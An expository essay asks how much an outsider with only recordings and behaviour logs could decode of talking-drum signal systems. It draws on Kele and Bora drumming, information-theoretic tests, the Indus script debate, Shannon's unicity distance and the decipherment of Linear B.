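# Can an outsider work out what a signal system means? Drum messages, codebreaking and the limits of observation

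## How drum messages work, and what the outsider is asked to do

People use talking drums to send messages to listeners who may be several miles away. The best-known drums come from West and Central Africa, but people in the Amazon and Papua New Guinea use them too, and elsewhere people whistle their messages or play them on flutes, horns and xylophones. A speech surrogate carries a spoken language by drum, whistle or other instrument, keeping only some features of speech. *Systems of Communication* (2021), a survey of how people communicate with speech surrogates, draws on a database of roughly 200 such systems in more than 100 language varieties. It lists uses about as varied as those of ordinary talk, including calling people to mourn, coordinating a hunt, asking for money, courting and ridicule.

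Some drum signals have no apparent link with the sounds of speech. In parts of Oceania and South America, a pattern of beats stands directly for a word or phrase, and scholars disagree about whether to count this as surrogate speech. *Systems of Communication* does, partly because people use these signals for the same purposes as those based on speech sounds. Knowing how the local language sounds would help an outsider a great deal with speech-based signals but hardly at all with the others, and it isn't obvious from the beats which kind one is hearing.

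Suppose someone has years of recorded drumming from a group of villages and a dated log of what the villagers did before and after each message. This person has never spoken with a drummer, doesn't know the local language and has nobody to ask. How much of what the drumming meant could they work out? This report calls this person the outsider, and anyone who sends or receives the signals as part of their own life a user. There seems to be no published source on exactly this case, but codebreakers with an intercepted text, biologists with recordings of animal calls and engineers looking at the numbers inside a neural network face similar problems.

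The closest published example of the outsider's position is the opening scene of *Drum Talk Is the African's "Wireless"* (Natural History, 1942) by A. I. Good, who knew the Bulu people of southern Cameroon. A traveller in the forest hears a drum in a town a mile away. The drummer beats one figure several times, pausing in the same places each time, and then changes to another. Twenty minutes later the traveller reaches the town and finds the chief waiting with a present of two eggs. In Good's account, a companion on the path explains that the drummer was calling the chief because a white man was coming. The outsider observes a few thousand scenes like this one, with no companion to explain them.

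### Four levels of access

How much the outsider can work out depends on what kind of contact with the users the case allows. There are four levels of contact, and each includes what the earlier ones offer.

1. Signals only. The outsider can measure pitches and gaps, count strokes and look for sequences that recur. Codebreakers often work from this much, and they have a name, the unicity distance, for the length of coded text beyond which, on average, only one key gives a sensible reading.
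2. Signals and observed behaviour. The outsider also knows that the chief came back, that people ran towards the river, that nobody did anything.
3. Experiments on receivers. The outsider may play a recorded or artificial signal to the villagers and measure how they respond, which biologists call a playback experiment. They could alter one stroke and see whether the chief still comes.
4. Conversation with users. The outsider may ask what a message meant, and ask again when the answer makes no sense.

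The outsider of the thought experiment has recordings and a log, and may neither experiment nor ask.

John Carrington, a British Baptist missionary in the Belgian Congo, became the main authority on the drums of the upper river. His *Four-Toned Announcements on Mbole Talking Gongs* describes his surprise at hearing four distinct notes in a Mbole village, since every spoken language he had met in the area had only two essential tones. The drummer turned out to be standing between two instruments. He beat the announcements on the small one and punctuated them with a short refrain on the large one, though he could have played everything on the large one. Someone who had only the recordings, and lacked Carrington's knowledge of the speech, would have good reason to count four signs where two carry the words. They might still catch the mistake, because the drummer often finished by repeating the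 whole set of announcements on the large instrument, and a careful comparison would show the same sequences at a lower pitch.

### Three things that success could mean

One episode in the same announcements helps decide what would count as having worked out the drums. While a family prepares a ceremony at which its boys take new names, the drummer sometimes asks people passing on the road for a small gift. Carrington recorded what one drummer beat when a cyclist came by, in which the drummer called the bicycle a canoe of oulu wood, with paddles, originating from the white man. A passer-by who understands shouts the customary greeting and hands over some coins or cigarettes. If the passer-by ignores the message, the drummer beats out an insult, which in the recorded case was "stupid goat".

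An outsider with a good log could learn to predict that a certain run of strokes comes when a stranger passes, that a shout and a coin often follow, and that a different run of strokes comes if they don't. That is one kind of success, and the outsider can achieve it without knowing what any stroke stands for.

A correct translation requires more, because it has to give both the literal words and the message they convey. The words are about a canoe and its paddles, but the message is a request to a man on a bicycle. Good insists on the same distinction among the Bulu, whose drummers used a stock of fixed sentences. To announce a death, they drummed only that someone folds hands on breast. Their warning about a leopard didn't mention a leopard, and they called a man named Ndongo by drumming that a hill is a great thing. An outsider could interpret the messages correctly for years without knowing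 the words, or, with a dictionary but nobody in the village to explain the messages, could understand only the words.

Another task is to understand the drumming as its users do. The Mbole listener recognises an old phrase for a canoe, now extended to a new machine, and knows what he owes and what he will hear if he doesn't pay. The linguist Akinbo, in UBC Language Sciences' *Quite a conundrum*, points out that drummers often mock people through proverbs, and that a listener who doesn't know the proverb may not realise he is the target. Even someone who plays the signals may not understand them. A visiting drummer in Ghana, writing in The American Conservative, had been playing for several years before a local musician told him what the bell and the small drums meant.

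This last standard shouldn't be set at perfect comprehension, because many users don't reach it. *Systems of Communication* reports fieldwork by Paul Neeley in Mekomba, a village in Cameroon where a catechist drummed people to church twice a week. Few residents understood all the words, but everyone knew what they were being called to do. Fluency in the spoken language isn't enough to understand every word, since drumming conventions differ between places only a few kilometres apart. In the Central African Republic, by contrast, any speaker of Banda-Linda can reportedly follow that community's drum messages. Good sat in a house, out of sight of a drummer, with three or four men who between them identified 52 personal drum names in about twenty minutes, each within five to ten seconds. So an outsider who grasps only the general drift of a message may be doing about as well as some villagers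 and much worse than others.

### The Kele code

The system Carrington knew best belongs to the Lokele, a fishing people who live on the Congo River west of Kisangani and speak Kele, also called Lokele. Their instrument is strictly a slit-gong, a hollowed log with a long narrow opening, though nearly everyone calls it a drum. Each lip of the slit gives a different note.

Two notes can carry something of Kele because the language is tonal. Each syllable has a high or a low tone, and changing the tones changes the word. Carrington, in *The Musical Dimension of Perception in the Upper Congo, Zaire*, gives the example of *longo*, which means "mountain" when its tones are high-low, "irritation" when they are low-low, and "eggshell" or "skull" when they are low-high. High-high is possible, but no such word exists. The verb form *eneke* has eight possible tone patterns, and Kele uses four of them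 to distinguish "see!", "let him see", "don't let him see" and "he saw". To send a word, the drummer strikes the high lip for each high syllable and the low lip for each low one, which conveys the tones but not the vowels or consonants.

A word of *n* syllables has 2^*n* possible patterns, which gives 4 for two syllables, 8 for three and 16 for four. If a language had just 400 two-syllable nouns, each pattern would stand for 100 of them on average. In *Drum Language and Literature*, Ruth Finnegan, drawing on Carrington, reports that the Kele words for manioc, plantain, "above" and "forest" all sound the same on the drum. *Songe* (moon) and *koko* (fowl) also sound alike, because both are two high strokes.

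Drummers deal with this by replacing the short word with a longer stock phrase. The moon becomes "the moon looks down on the earth", and the fowl becomes "the fowl, the little one that says kiokio", in the English given by TIME's *Education* after a correspondent visited Carrington in 1954. The phrase for manioc describes it as remaining in the fallow garden, and the phrase for plantain describes a bunch that someone must prop up when ripe. A comment under Languagehat's *Drum Language* quotes the Kele for the moon phrase from Carrington's book, *songe li tange la manga*, along with the syllables that people shout when they imitate the drum. Those syllables give the strokes as high, high, low, high, and then four lows. With eight strokes instead of two, the signal for the moon is one of 256 possible patterns rather than one of 4.

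This is the usual explanation, but it is incomplete. Lucas James, in *Enphrasing isn't just about disambiguation*, asks why a listener shouldn't hear "the fowl looks down at the earth", which would have the same strokes, since a bird is as likely as the moon to look down. He answers that listeners know these phrases by rote. The community has a phrase about the moon looking down but none about the fowl looking down, so the second reading never comes up. Making a message longer removes ambiguity only if the listener is choosing from a short list, because one can say far more things in eight syllables than in two.

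Longer phrases do help when the list of phrases is short. Good guessed that his helpers knew 200 or more drum names. As a rough calculation, suppose that 200 phrases, which make 19,900 pairs, fell at random among the possible patterns. If every phrase had eight strokes, each pair would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching, and we would expect about 78 pairs to be impossible to tell apart. With twenty strokes there are over a million patterns, and the expected number of such pairs falls to about 0.02. Real tones aren't random and real phrases differ in length, so these figures are only an illustration, but they suggest why drum names tend to be whole sentences.

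All this makes messages long. An announcement from Carrington's thesis, which James reprints, tells villagers that the missionary is coming up-river tomorrow and that they should bring water and firewood to his house. It takes 15 words in spoken Kele and 56 on the drum. The missionary becomes a "white man spirit from the forest", with a further phrase about the leaf used for roofs. "Tomorrow" becomes a phrase about tomorrow having risen on high in the sky. "His house" becomes a house with shingles high up above, followed by the entire phrase for the white man again. The drummed version has a little under four words for each spoken one, while popular accounts usually give a figure of eight. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since Carrington says that drummers also repeat each phrase and add special openings and closings. Beating everything in the example twice would bring the ratio to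 about seven and a half, though this is a generous estimate because some of the 56 words are already repeats.

Engineers use the word "redundancy" for this kind of surplus, in which a message carries more signal than it needs so that a listener can recover from loss or confusion. It works for messages that the stock of phrases covers. Among the Bulu these were few, as Good counted scarcely a dozen messages in regular use apart from the names. Kele drummers could evidently do more, because they would not have kept a ready-made announcement about a missionary's firewood. James takes it to be a fairly new message assembled from old parts.

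To test the limits of the drums, the correspondent for TIME had Carrington place two drummers 200 yards apart and give one of them a sentence about that year's baseball final, reworded as "The Giants beat the Redskins in the competition". The other drummer reported that the crocodile had got the better of the leopard. The correspondent thought this was close enough and said his doubts were gone. I would not call it close by his own standard, that of a news report. The drummer correctly reported that one contestant had beaten another, but got both names wrong.

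No one wrote down what the first drummer beat. He may have used a familiar phrase about a crocodile because there was none for a baseball team. If so, the listener made no mistake.

Even people who grew up with the language can't recover words from tones unless the tones stand for an agreed phrase. Carrington tells of a police and military band in Kisangani whose lead trumpeter broke off a popular song to play a burst of two-note phrases. The crowd recognised it as signalling and cheered. The trumpeter refused to say what it meant, and Carrington suspected that it meant nothing in particular. Small boys nearby soon made up ribald words to fit it anyway. An outsider would have recorded a signal and an excited crowd that seemed to understand it.

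Other drum systems keep more of speech than Kele drumming does. In Banda-Linda drumming, according to Cloarec Heiss (2016), the gap between two beats can depend on the kind of consonant between the vowels, and two neighbouring vowels with the same tone become one lengthened beat. These timing details help listeners divide the stream into units of meaning. An outsider who wrote down only "high" and "low" would lose them before beginning the analysis.

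### What travellers guessed, and how Carrington learned

Europeans observed African drumming long before any of them could understand its messages. *A Comparative Study of some Central African Gong-Languages* (Carrington, 1949) collects several of their reports, which give some idea of what an outsider can learn by observation. In 1685 a French traveller, de la Courbe, wrote that a king could make his will known by having his great drum beaten in a certain way, and that other drummers passed the message on until the whole island knew. He said he hadn't heard this himself but that people had assured him it was true. Francis Moore, in a book of 1767, described a very large drum that townspeople beat only when an enemy approached or on some other extraordinary occasion, to call their neighbours to help. Mungo Park noticed in 1795 that a drum partly regulated the movements of wrestlers.

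Park was right, and Good later described Bulu drummers warning a wrestler of a coming hold. But these men had evidence only of the occasion and the effect. Moore's account would fit a plain alarm as well as a sentence. Carrington says only that it probably refers to drumming based on language, and he relies on later exploration for that. Henry Morton Stanley did worse at first. According to Road Scholar's *science of the talking drum*, he took the booming he heard in the Congo as a sign that warriors were about to attack him, and only on a later stay concluded that the drums conveyed language, clear "to the initiated".

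The members of the Niger Expedition of 1841 got further because they ran a test. They had heard that people could converse over long distances on little gourd flutes, so they persuaded some players to move apart and had an interpreter give one of them sentences to send. They then cross-examined the others and found that everything had come through. They also asked about war drums, and Carrington credits them with learning to tell conventional signals from signalling based on language. To do this they needed an experiment and an interpreter, which the outsider doesn't have.

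Outsiders knew that the signals carried language long before they knew how. By Carrington's account, nobody suggested a connection with the tones of speech until the end of the nineteenth century, and then only tentatively. The detailed studies he cites begin in the 1930s, some 250 years after de la Courbe. We shouldn't read too much into this delay, because travellers were passing through, few were trying to solve the problem, and none had years of recordings to go back over.

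Carrington was also baffled at first. When he reached his post in the Congo, the whole village seemed to know exactly when he and his wife would arrive, though there was no telephone or telegraph nearby. Soon afterwards, a man with a guitar invited him to hide a coin in the clothing of anyone in a ring of friends, and said that another man, who hadn't seen where it went, would find it. Carrington hid the coin and listened closely to the guitar. The other man found it easily, then did so again, but Carrington could detect no message in the playing.

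He had controlled what the message had to be about, heard the signal at close range and seen the response, but he lacked the language. He realised how the villagers had done it some years after the game with the coin, when he had begun to study how tone works in speech. The order of his publications, as Aequatoria lists them, fits this account, with studies of the tones of spoken Lokele in 1940 and 1943 and a paper on its drum language in 1944. He also had a teacher, an old drum master whose name TIME gives as Lifindiki Tuaytolo.

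## Telling that drumming carries messages, and finding its units

The outsider starts with sound files, and has to turn them into something countable before asking whether they mean anything.

The first step is to find where each stroke begins. A program can track loudness over time and mark a stroke wherever the loudness jumps above a threshold that rises and falls with the recording. In *Perception of Nigerian Dùndún Talking Drum Performances as Speech-Like vs. Music-Like*, Durojaye, Fink and colleagues (2021) did this for the dùndún, the hourglass-shaped talking drum of the Yorùbá in south-west Nigeria. They corrected the marks by hand where the program failed.

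Next, the outsider sorts the strokes into types, which is easy on drums with clearly different pitches. The Bora of the north-west Amazon, for example, send messages on a pair of slit drums. In the recordings analysed in *Reducing language to rhythm* (Seifart, Meyer and colleagues, 2018), the high drum sounds at about 140 Hz and the low one at about 95 Hz.

The Senegalese sabar is harder. Its players are griots, hereditary poets and musicians, who strike it with one hand and a stick. Winter (2014), in *On the Grammar of a Senegalese Drum Language*, lists six basic strokes. Two of them, *gin* and *pin*, sound nearly the same on one type of sabar, but players treat them as different. The *pax* stroke has several named variants. Players also hear *rwan* as a single unit, although it usually consists of a hand stroke followed by a stick stroke. Someone sorting by sound alone could easily merge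 *gin* and *pin*, split *pax* into three and count *rwan* as two strokes.

Then the outsider looks for sequences that recur, and for what tends to come before and after them. Bora drumming suits this well because it is so repetitive. The drummer who contributed most to the recordings beat 2,030 words, but only 231 different ones. Messages calling someone follow a fixed order, with stock phrases around the slots for the person's clan, name and task. Nearly every noun ends in one two-beat marker and nearly every verb in another. In ordinary speech these endings mean "deceased" and "repeatedly", but on the drum they only mark the preceding word as a noun or a verb. An outsider could find these patterns without knowing any Bora, but the parts that recur most, and so are easiest to find, carry the least information.

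### Measuring whether order matters

Once the strokes are a string of symbols, two quantities from information theory help to test it for structure. Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a stroke when we know only how common each type is:

E = −Σᵢ P(i) log₂ P(i)

Here P(i) is the share of strokes belonging to type i, and the sum runs over all types. With logarithms to base 2, the answer comes in bits. Two equally common strokes give 1 bit, as a fair coin does, and a drummer who only ever used one stroke would give 0. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains when we also know the stroke just before:

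C = −Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ P(j|i) log₂ P(j|i)

where P(j|i) is the probability that stroke j comes next after stroke i.

In the sequence H H L H H L H H L, where H is a high stroke and L a low one, six of the nine strokes are high, so the entropy is −(2/3 × log₂ 2/3 + 1/3 × log₂ 1/3), or about 0.92 bits. A high stroke is followed by another high three times and by a low three times, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The first two low strokes are each followed by a high, and the third ends the sequence, so there is no uncertainty about what follows a low. Weighting these values by how common the two strokes are gives a conditional entropy of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0, or about 0.67 bits. Knowing the previous stroke therefore removes about a quarter of a bit of uncertainty.

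Nine strokes are far too few for this to be good evidence of order. Of the 84 ways to arrange six highs and three lows, 37 give a conditional entropy this low or lower. If the same pattern went on for 900 strokes, a random shuffle would practically never give a value as low. Comparing the real sequence with shuffled copies is a good general test, because shuffling keeps the frequencies and destroys only the order.

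The nine strokes are also a repeating three-beat loop, so anyone who remembers the last two strokes can predict the next one with certainty. The conditional entropy is still well above zero because it accounts for only one previous stroke. A middling value therefore doesn't mean that the drummer is choosing anything.

Real drumming has similar rules. In Bora, two low tones can't come in a row except at the end of a phrase, so a high beat usually follows a low one. Of the eight conceivable tone patterns for a three-syllable word, only three are normally possible at any given place in a phrase. An outsider who measured this would rightly conclude that the order isn't random. But Seifart and colleagues explain that the tones mostly mark grammar and the edges of phrases, and very rarely distinguish one word from another.

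### Hearing speech in a drum

Dance rhythms have structure too, so the outsider needs a way to separate playing that carries words from playing that doesn't. Durojaye and colleagues tested whether people can do this by ear. A professional drummer recorded 36 short pieces on the dùndún, half proverbs and praise poetry and half dance rhythms. Three other professional drummers sorted them, and the researchers kept the 30 on which all three agreed, 15 of each kind and about seven seconds long on average. They played these online to 107 people, who had to label each one speech-like or music-like. Of the listeners, 51 already knew of the drum, and 28 of those spoke Yorùbá.

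The listeners mistook music for speech 12% of the time and speech for music 29% of the time. Since there were equal numbers of both, they were right about 80% of the time. The paper gives the average accuracy as 66%, but this is probably a slip. Its main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 means guessing and 1 is a perfect score, and the average of 0.61 is close to what the error rates imply. People who had never heard of the drum averaged 0.46, well above chance, while people who knew of it averaged about 0.79. Speaking Yorùbá can't fully explain the difference, because people who knew the drum but not the language also did better than the newcomers.

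The dance pieces had a steadier pulse. The speech pieces were louder, with longer gaps between strokes and smaller changes in loudness from one stroke to the next. Listeners' answers tracked steadiness and loudness. The researchers couldn't test the length of the gaps separately, because it rose and fell too closely with loudness. Listeners also tended to hear speech when the pitch moved around a lot, though pitch movement didn't reliably differ between the two kinds of playing. The rate at which loudness rises and falls separates speech from much Western music, but it didn't separate speech from dance here, because both peaked at around five times a second.

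I wouldn't rely much on the loudness result, since one drummer played every piece. Steadiness looks more promising because a similar difference appears in Bora drumming. Bora drummers keep an even beat and use all four pitches of the two drums when performing memorised ritual pieces, but use only two pitches and unevenly spaced beats for messages. An outsider with enough recordings could probably find both styles.

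An outsider would still have to work out which style carried the words. The listeners in the experiment had a large advantage because they had read a short introduction to the drum and its uses, and they knew from the task that some pieces were speech-like and others music-like.

### What the wrong units do

A transcript of highs and lows keeps most of what matters in a Kele drum message, but it would lose much of a Bora message because it leaves out the rhythm. Even earlier linguists who knew Bora well had claimed that rhythm plays no role in its drumming.

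Seifart and colleagues analysed 169 messages from five Bora drummers, with detailed measurements for two of the drummers. Bora drummers give each syllable one beat, so the length of the gaps between beats can carry other information. The length depended on the sounds between the start of one vowel and the start of the next. The gap was shortest for a short vowel alone, and grew longer for a short vowel with one consonant after it, then a long vowel with one consonant, then a vowel with two consonants. The steps were only about 20 milliseconds, but the order was the same for both drummers and also appeared in their ordinary speech.

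The researchers first had to decide where one unit ends and the next begins. Dividing the words into syllables, as most of us would, explained 23% of the variation in the gaps (as adjusted R², which allows for the number of categories), while dividing them from vowel to vowel explained 28%. The improvement was modest, but the vowel-to-vowel units also fell into a sensible order, whereas the syllables gave a nonsensical ranking in which adding a consonant to the front of a syllable seemed to make it shorter.

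These small differences matter a great deal to the listener. The 18 three-syllable personal names in the recordings share only two tone patterns, so hearing the tones narrows the choice to nine names on average. The names have seven rhythms, so hearing the rhythm narrows it to two or three. The phrases for "to go fishing" and "to bring firewood" have identical tones and differ in a single gap, but Bora listeners could tell them apart even in isolation.

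If the outsider has written down only the pitches, fishing and firewood become the same signal. In the log, this signal is followed by a trip to the river on some days and to the forest on others, so the outsider would naturally conclude that it is a vague call to work. The noun and verb markers also have the same tones, so the grammar that had seemed easy to find would be missed too. To tell these signals apart, the outsider would have to go back to the sound.

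Even with the timings, finding the units wouldn't be easy. If the type of unit explains little more than a quarter of the variation in the gaps between beats, any single gap is a poor guide, and an outsider would need to average over many repetitions of the same phrase. The researchers also had a native speaker to tell them what each beat stood for, so they could discard the roughly 5% of messages in which the drummer had slipped. An outsider couldn't do this without a way to tell a slip from a new word.

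Sabar drumming poses a different problem because its strokes don't follow the sounds of speech. Wolof, the main language of the griots whom Winter interviewed, has no tones. The griots match rhythms to words from a learned vocabulary, with little regard for the number of syllables. The Wolof word for "white", *weex*, has one syllable. Griots in one family play it as a single *rwe*, and those in another play it as eight strokes. "Hurry up" and "at leisure" have the same twelve strokes in the same order, but "at leisure" is played much more slowly. An outsider who removed differences in tempo, which is sensible when drummers play at different speeds, would be unable to tell these opposites apart.

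Players also add *gin* strokes at the beginning or end of a rhythm for style, and Winter himself couldn't always tell which of them belonged to the sentence. One family plays "bring me some bread" as *tan tan gin gin*. They add another *gin gin* to ask for big bread, or *gin tac* to ask for tasty bread. With enough examples, the outsider might notice that the sentence is played both with and without these endings, but the ending for "big" looks exactly like strokes added for style.

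A drum can have words and rules for combining them and still work mainly as music. Griots often recite the words while they play, and by Winter's account nobody expects listeners to work out the meaning from the drum, so this grammar doesn't show that the audience is receiving messages. The vocabulary is also small. One griot played "I go wash my child" but laughed when the interviewer asked for "I go wash my car", because he had no rhythm for "car".

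### Can statistics identify a language?

Some researchers have hoped to avoid these difficulties by using statistics alone to tell whether a set of signs encodes language. The best-known attempt concerns the Indus signs, short rows of symbols on seals and tablets from a civilisation that flourished from about 2600 to 1900 BCE in what is now eastern Pakistan and north-western India. Nobody can read them. In 2004 Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued that they weren't writing.

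Rao, Yadav and colleagues, in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, replied in 2009 by measuring conditional entropy. They compared 1,548 lines of Indus text, containing about 7,000 signs of 417 types, with samples of English, Sumerian, Old Tamil and Sanskrit. They also made two artificial sets. In the first, any sign could follow any other with equal probability, and in the second, each sign had exactly one possible successor. Conditional entropy was very high in the first set and very low in the second. The Indus signs fell in between, among the languages. DNA and protein sequences had higher conditional entropy than the Indus signs, and a computer program had lower. Rao and colleagues concluded, fairly cautiously, that their results "increase the probability that the script represents language".

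Farmer, Sproat and Witzel (2009), in *A Refutation of the Claimed Refutation of the Nonlinguistic Nature*, objected mainly to the artificial sets. They argued that almost any symbols people actually use will be less random than dice and less rigid than a fixed chain, so falling in between shows only that the signs have some rough structure, which scholars had known since the 1920s. Rao's side answered in *Rebuttal of Sproat, Farmer, et al.’s supposed “refutation”* that the artificial sets were controls. They were, but controls at the two extremes can't show where real non-linguistic symbols would fall. Rao's original paper had cited the symbols of gods on Mesopotamian boundary stones as an example of rigid order. Sproat points out in *Ancient Symbols, Computational Linguistics, and the Reviewing Practices* that some of these symbols repeat on the same stone with different neighbours each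 time.

Sproat also produced a more damaging counterexample by generating artificial texts in which each sign was as common as in the Indus texts but didn't depend on the sign before it. These texts had no grammar, yet their conditional entropy curve looked like the Indus curve. Very unequal sign frequencies are enough to produce this curve, because rare signs add little uncertainty however they are arranged.

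The Indus signs may still follow an order. Rao and colleagues calculated perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next sign. Knowing the previous sign lowers it from about 69 to 27, and knowing more of the preceding signs barely changes it. I think that is decent evidence of order, but it is not evidence of language, since a list of gods or titles might also follow conventions of order.

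Rao's later defence, as Sproat reports it, was that conditional entropy is one piece of evidence to weigh with others. This is reasonable in principle, but a result is evidence for language only if languages produce it more often than other symbol systems do. If nine in ten languages and nine in ten systems of emblems fell in the middle range, a result in that range would not be evidence for either. Comparing the rates would take a large collection of real linguistic and non-linguistic symbol systems, and in 2010 Sproat complained that nobody had assembled one. He later ran tests of this sort himself, which he describes in Language Log's *From the American Association for the Advancement (?) of Science (?)*. Most of his trained classifiers grouped the Indus signs with the non-linguistic systems. He admits that the samples were small, and that one of his measures partly reflected the shortness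 of non-linguistic texts.

An outsider studying drum messages has better data for this kind of work than one studying the Indus script. The 417 Indus signs can form 173,889 possible pairs, but the texts contain only about 5,500 actual ones. Bora drumming has two pitches and four lengths of gap. Treating each combination as a unit gives eight units and 64 possible pairs, and the 169 recorded messages contain roughly 10,000 beats. The outsider could therefore measure the order of the strokes quite precisely. They could rule out random striking, and also a system in which each stroke determines the next, which could carry almost no information.

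More data would not settle whether the strokes stood for words, however, and the statistics can mislead in both directions. Sabar players produce plenty of structure for audiences who aren't expected to decode it. Bulu drumming did stand for words, but the drummers had scarcely a dozen regular messages apart from names, so their playing might look as rigid as a memorised ritual.

Sproat thinks only a verifiable decipherment can prove that signs are writing, and his opponents don't really disagree. Rao concedes in *Block Entropy Analysis* that a similar entropy pattern isn't sufficient proof, and according to Varnam's *New Paper* (2010), Rao and his colleagues accept that neither side can prove its case without a full decipherment. In *Statistical Analysis of the Indus Script Using n-Grams*, Yadav, Joglekar and colleagues (2010) attribute the lack of a decipherment to the small number of texts,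 the absence of any bilingual inscription and uncertainty about the underlying language. An outsider studying drumming has plenty of material, but also lacks a bilingual text and doesn't know the language.

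## Reading a code from the signals alone

Codebreakers regularly read messages without a bilingual text or help from the people who wrote them. An outsider with thousands of recorded drum messages might hope to do the same, so this section examines why codebreaking works and what codebreakers assume.

### How much coded text is enough

In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always in the same way. The list of replacements is the key. Suppose a codebreaker intercepts the five letters WNAIW. The first and last letters match, so the word can't be WATER, but it could be RIVER, TRUST, LABEL or EAGLE. A longer message rules out more keys, until only one gives sensible English.

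Claude Shannon showed how to estimate this length, the unicity distance, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* gives a short derivation, roughly as follows.

An alphabet of 26 letters could carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, per letter. English carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, because many combinations of letters never occur. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy, D. Only about one in 2^(Dr) strings of r letters makes sense.

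If the codebreaker tries a wrong key, the result is more or less a random string. With K possible keys, the number that we'd expect to give sensible text is therefore about

K × 2^(−Dr)

This falls to 1 when r = log₂ K / D. If all keys are equally likely, log₂ K is the entropy of the key, written H, so the unicity distance is

U = H / D

The letters of the alphabet can be rearranged in 26! ways, which is about 4 × 10²⁶, or 2^88.4. Dividing 88.4 bits by the redundancy of English, about 3.2 bits per letter, gives 27.6, so about 28 letters should be enough to identify the key. By the same formula, a 20-letter message leaves about 22 million workable keys, while for a 40-letter message the expected number of wrong keys that still produce sensible text is about a trillionth. The figures for short messages exaggerate the number of different readings, because keys that differ only in letters the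 message doesn't use give the same text.

The derivation assumes that all sensible texts of a given length are equally likely, which is false for short ones. For a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places, the formula gives a unicity distance of about 1.5 letters, which is far too low. For simple substitution, though, Pommerening says the result agrees well with experience. Lin (2024) gets the same formula in *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* by treating encryption as a noisy communication channel.

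We can use the formula to work out whether a text contains enough information to identify the key, but not how to find the key. For some codes, no amount of text is enough. If the key is random, as long as the message and never reused, every reading of the right length remains possible.

### What the codebreaker already knows

The codebreaker can reject wrong keys because they know English. Someone who had never seen English would have no reason to prefer RIVER to gibberish, and all 26! keys would look equally good to them after 28 letters or 28,000. The redundancy in Shannon's formula is only useful to someone who can recognise it, and the outsider doesn't know the language the drumming represents.

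A Kele speaker who knows the drum phrases could probably work out from a few strokes which of two recorded pitches is the high one, because there are only two possible keys. The outsider could also try both keys, but would get two strings of highs and lows with no way to choose between them.

Drumming also differs from a cipher because it loses information. Anyone with the key to a substitution cipher can recover every letter, but someone who knows exactly how a Kele drum represents tones can't use that knowledge alone to distinguish the word for manioc from the word for forest.

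The outsider might do better to treat each stock phrase as a single symbol, and the list of what the phrases mean as the key. Suppose there are 200 phrases, and the outsider somehow has a list of the 200 meanings but doesn't know which belongs to which. There are 200! ways to match them, so the key has an entropy of about 1,245 bits. If the outsider knew enough about village life that each phrase carried one bit of redundancy, they would need about 1,245 phrases of drumming to work out the key, which years of recordings would easily supply. If their knowledge provided only a hundredth of a bit per phrase, they would need about 124,500.

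These figures are only illustrative, but they show that the outsider has to know in advance what the villagers are likely to say and in what order, and can't learn this by hearing more drumming. A good list of possible messages helps. Someone who has the texts of six novels can identify more than 99% of the distinct 18-letter passages in them from the enciphered version alone, even though 18 letters is well short of 28. But the outsider has no such collection of Kele messages.

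### From sign patterns to Greek

People who decipher ancient scripts often begin without knowing the language, which makes their position more like the outsider's. The best example is Linear B, a script on clay tablets that archaeologists found at Knossos in Crete from 1900, and later on the Greek mainland. The tablets were accounts, with numerals and small pictures of the goods. The scribes separated words with short strokes and used nearly 90 signs for sounds, too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for each word. This suggested that each sign stood for a syllable.

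In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober worked on the signs without guessing at their sounds. She found groups of words that began alike and ended differently, as words do in a language that marks grammar with endings. Some came in sets of three. If we number the signs, one such set looks like this:

- 1-2-3
- 1-2-4-5
- 1-2-4-6

Kober reasoned that the word's stem probably ended in a consonant. In a syllabic script, that consonant has to share a sign with the vowel that follows it, so signs 3 and 4 should have the same consonant but different vowels. She also compared different words with the same grammatical ending to find pairs of signs that probably shared a vowel. In 1948 she published a small grid of ten signs, arranged by shared consonants and vowels, without assigning a sound to any of them.

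After Kober died in 1950, Michael Ventris, a British architect, extended the grid using newly published tablets from Pylos on the mainland. He also noticed that a few signs were especially common at the start of words. These were probably plain vowels, because a syllabic script mostly needs a separate sign for a vowel when no consonant comes before it.

The grid still had no sounds. In 1952 Ventris guessed that some of Kober's sets, which appeared at Knossos but not at Pylos, were Cretan place names and words formed from them. Using a few sound values from a later Cypriot script that scholars could already read, he tried reading one name as *a-mi-ni-so*, for Amnisos, the harbour near Knossos. Because the grid linked the signs, each new value fixed the consonant of a whole row or the vowel of a whole column. The set of three above could then be read as *ko-no-so* (Knossos), *ko-no-si-jo* (a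 man from Knossos) and *ko-no-si-ja* (a woman from Knossos). Signs 3 and 4 were *so* and *si*, which share a consonant, as Kober had reasoned.

Ventris had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, but the words that emerged looked like an early form of Greek. In 1953, a tablet with pictures of tripods and jars, which had played no part in the decipherment, gave strong confirmation. With his sound values, the word beside the tripods read *ti-ri-po-de*. The jars had four handles, three or none, and the Greek words beside them matched the number of handles in each picture.

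Kober worked out more from the signals alone than one might have thought possible, but only how the signs related to one another. The sounds were worked out from place names that had survived in Greek literature and from the Cypriot script, and the meanings from knowledge of Greek.

An outsider listening to drums could imitate parts of this, and might find where in a message the names of people or villages go. But they couldn't use a map to work out the code as Ventris did, because drummers don't spell out names. The Bulu, for example, drummed Ndongo's name as a sentence about a hill. With only two tones, there is also no grid to fill in, so a correct guess about one phrase gives little help with the next.

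### Decipherment by computer

Programs have since repeated some of this work, starting with Ugaritic, a language written on clay tablets in ancient Syria. Archaeologists first found the tablets in about 1929, and scholars could read them by 1932. *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010) describes how the scholars did it. The script had only 30 signs, so it was probably an alphabet, and the place where the tablets were found suggested a Semitic language like Hebrew. Hans Bauer, a German cryptographer and Semitic scholar, matched two letters to Hebrew letters that appeared in similar prefixes and suffixes. He then guessed that a word on an axe meant "axe". He was right about the meaning, though a colleague later corrected the sounds he had assigned.

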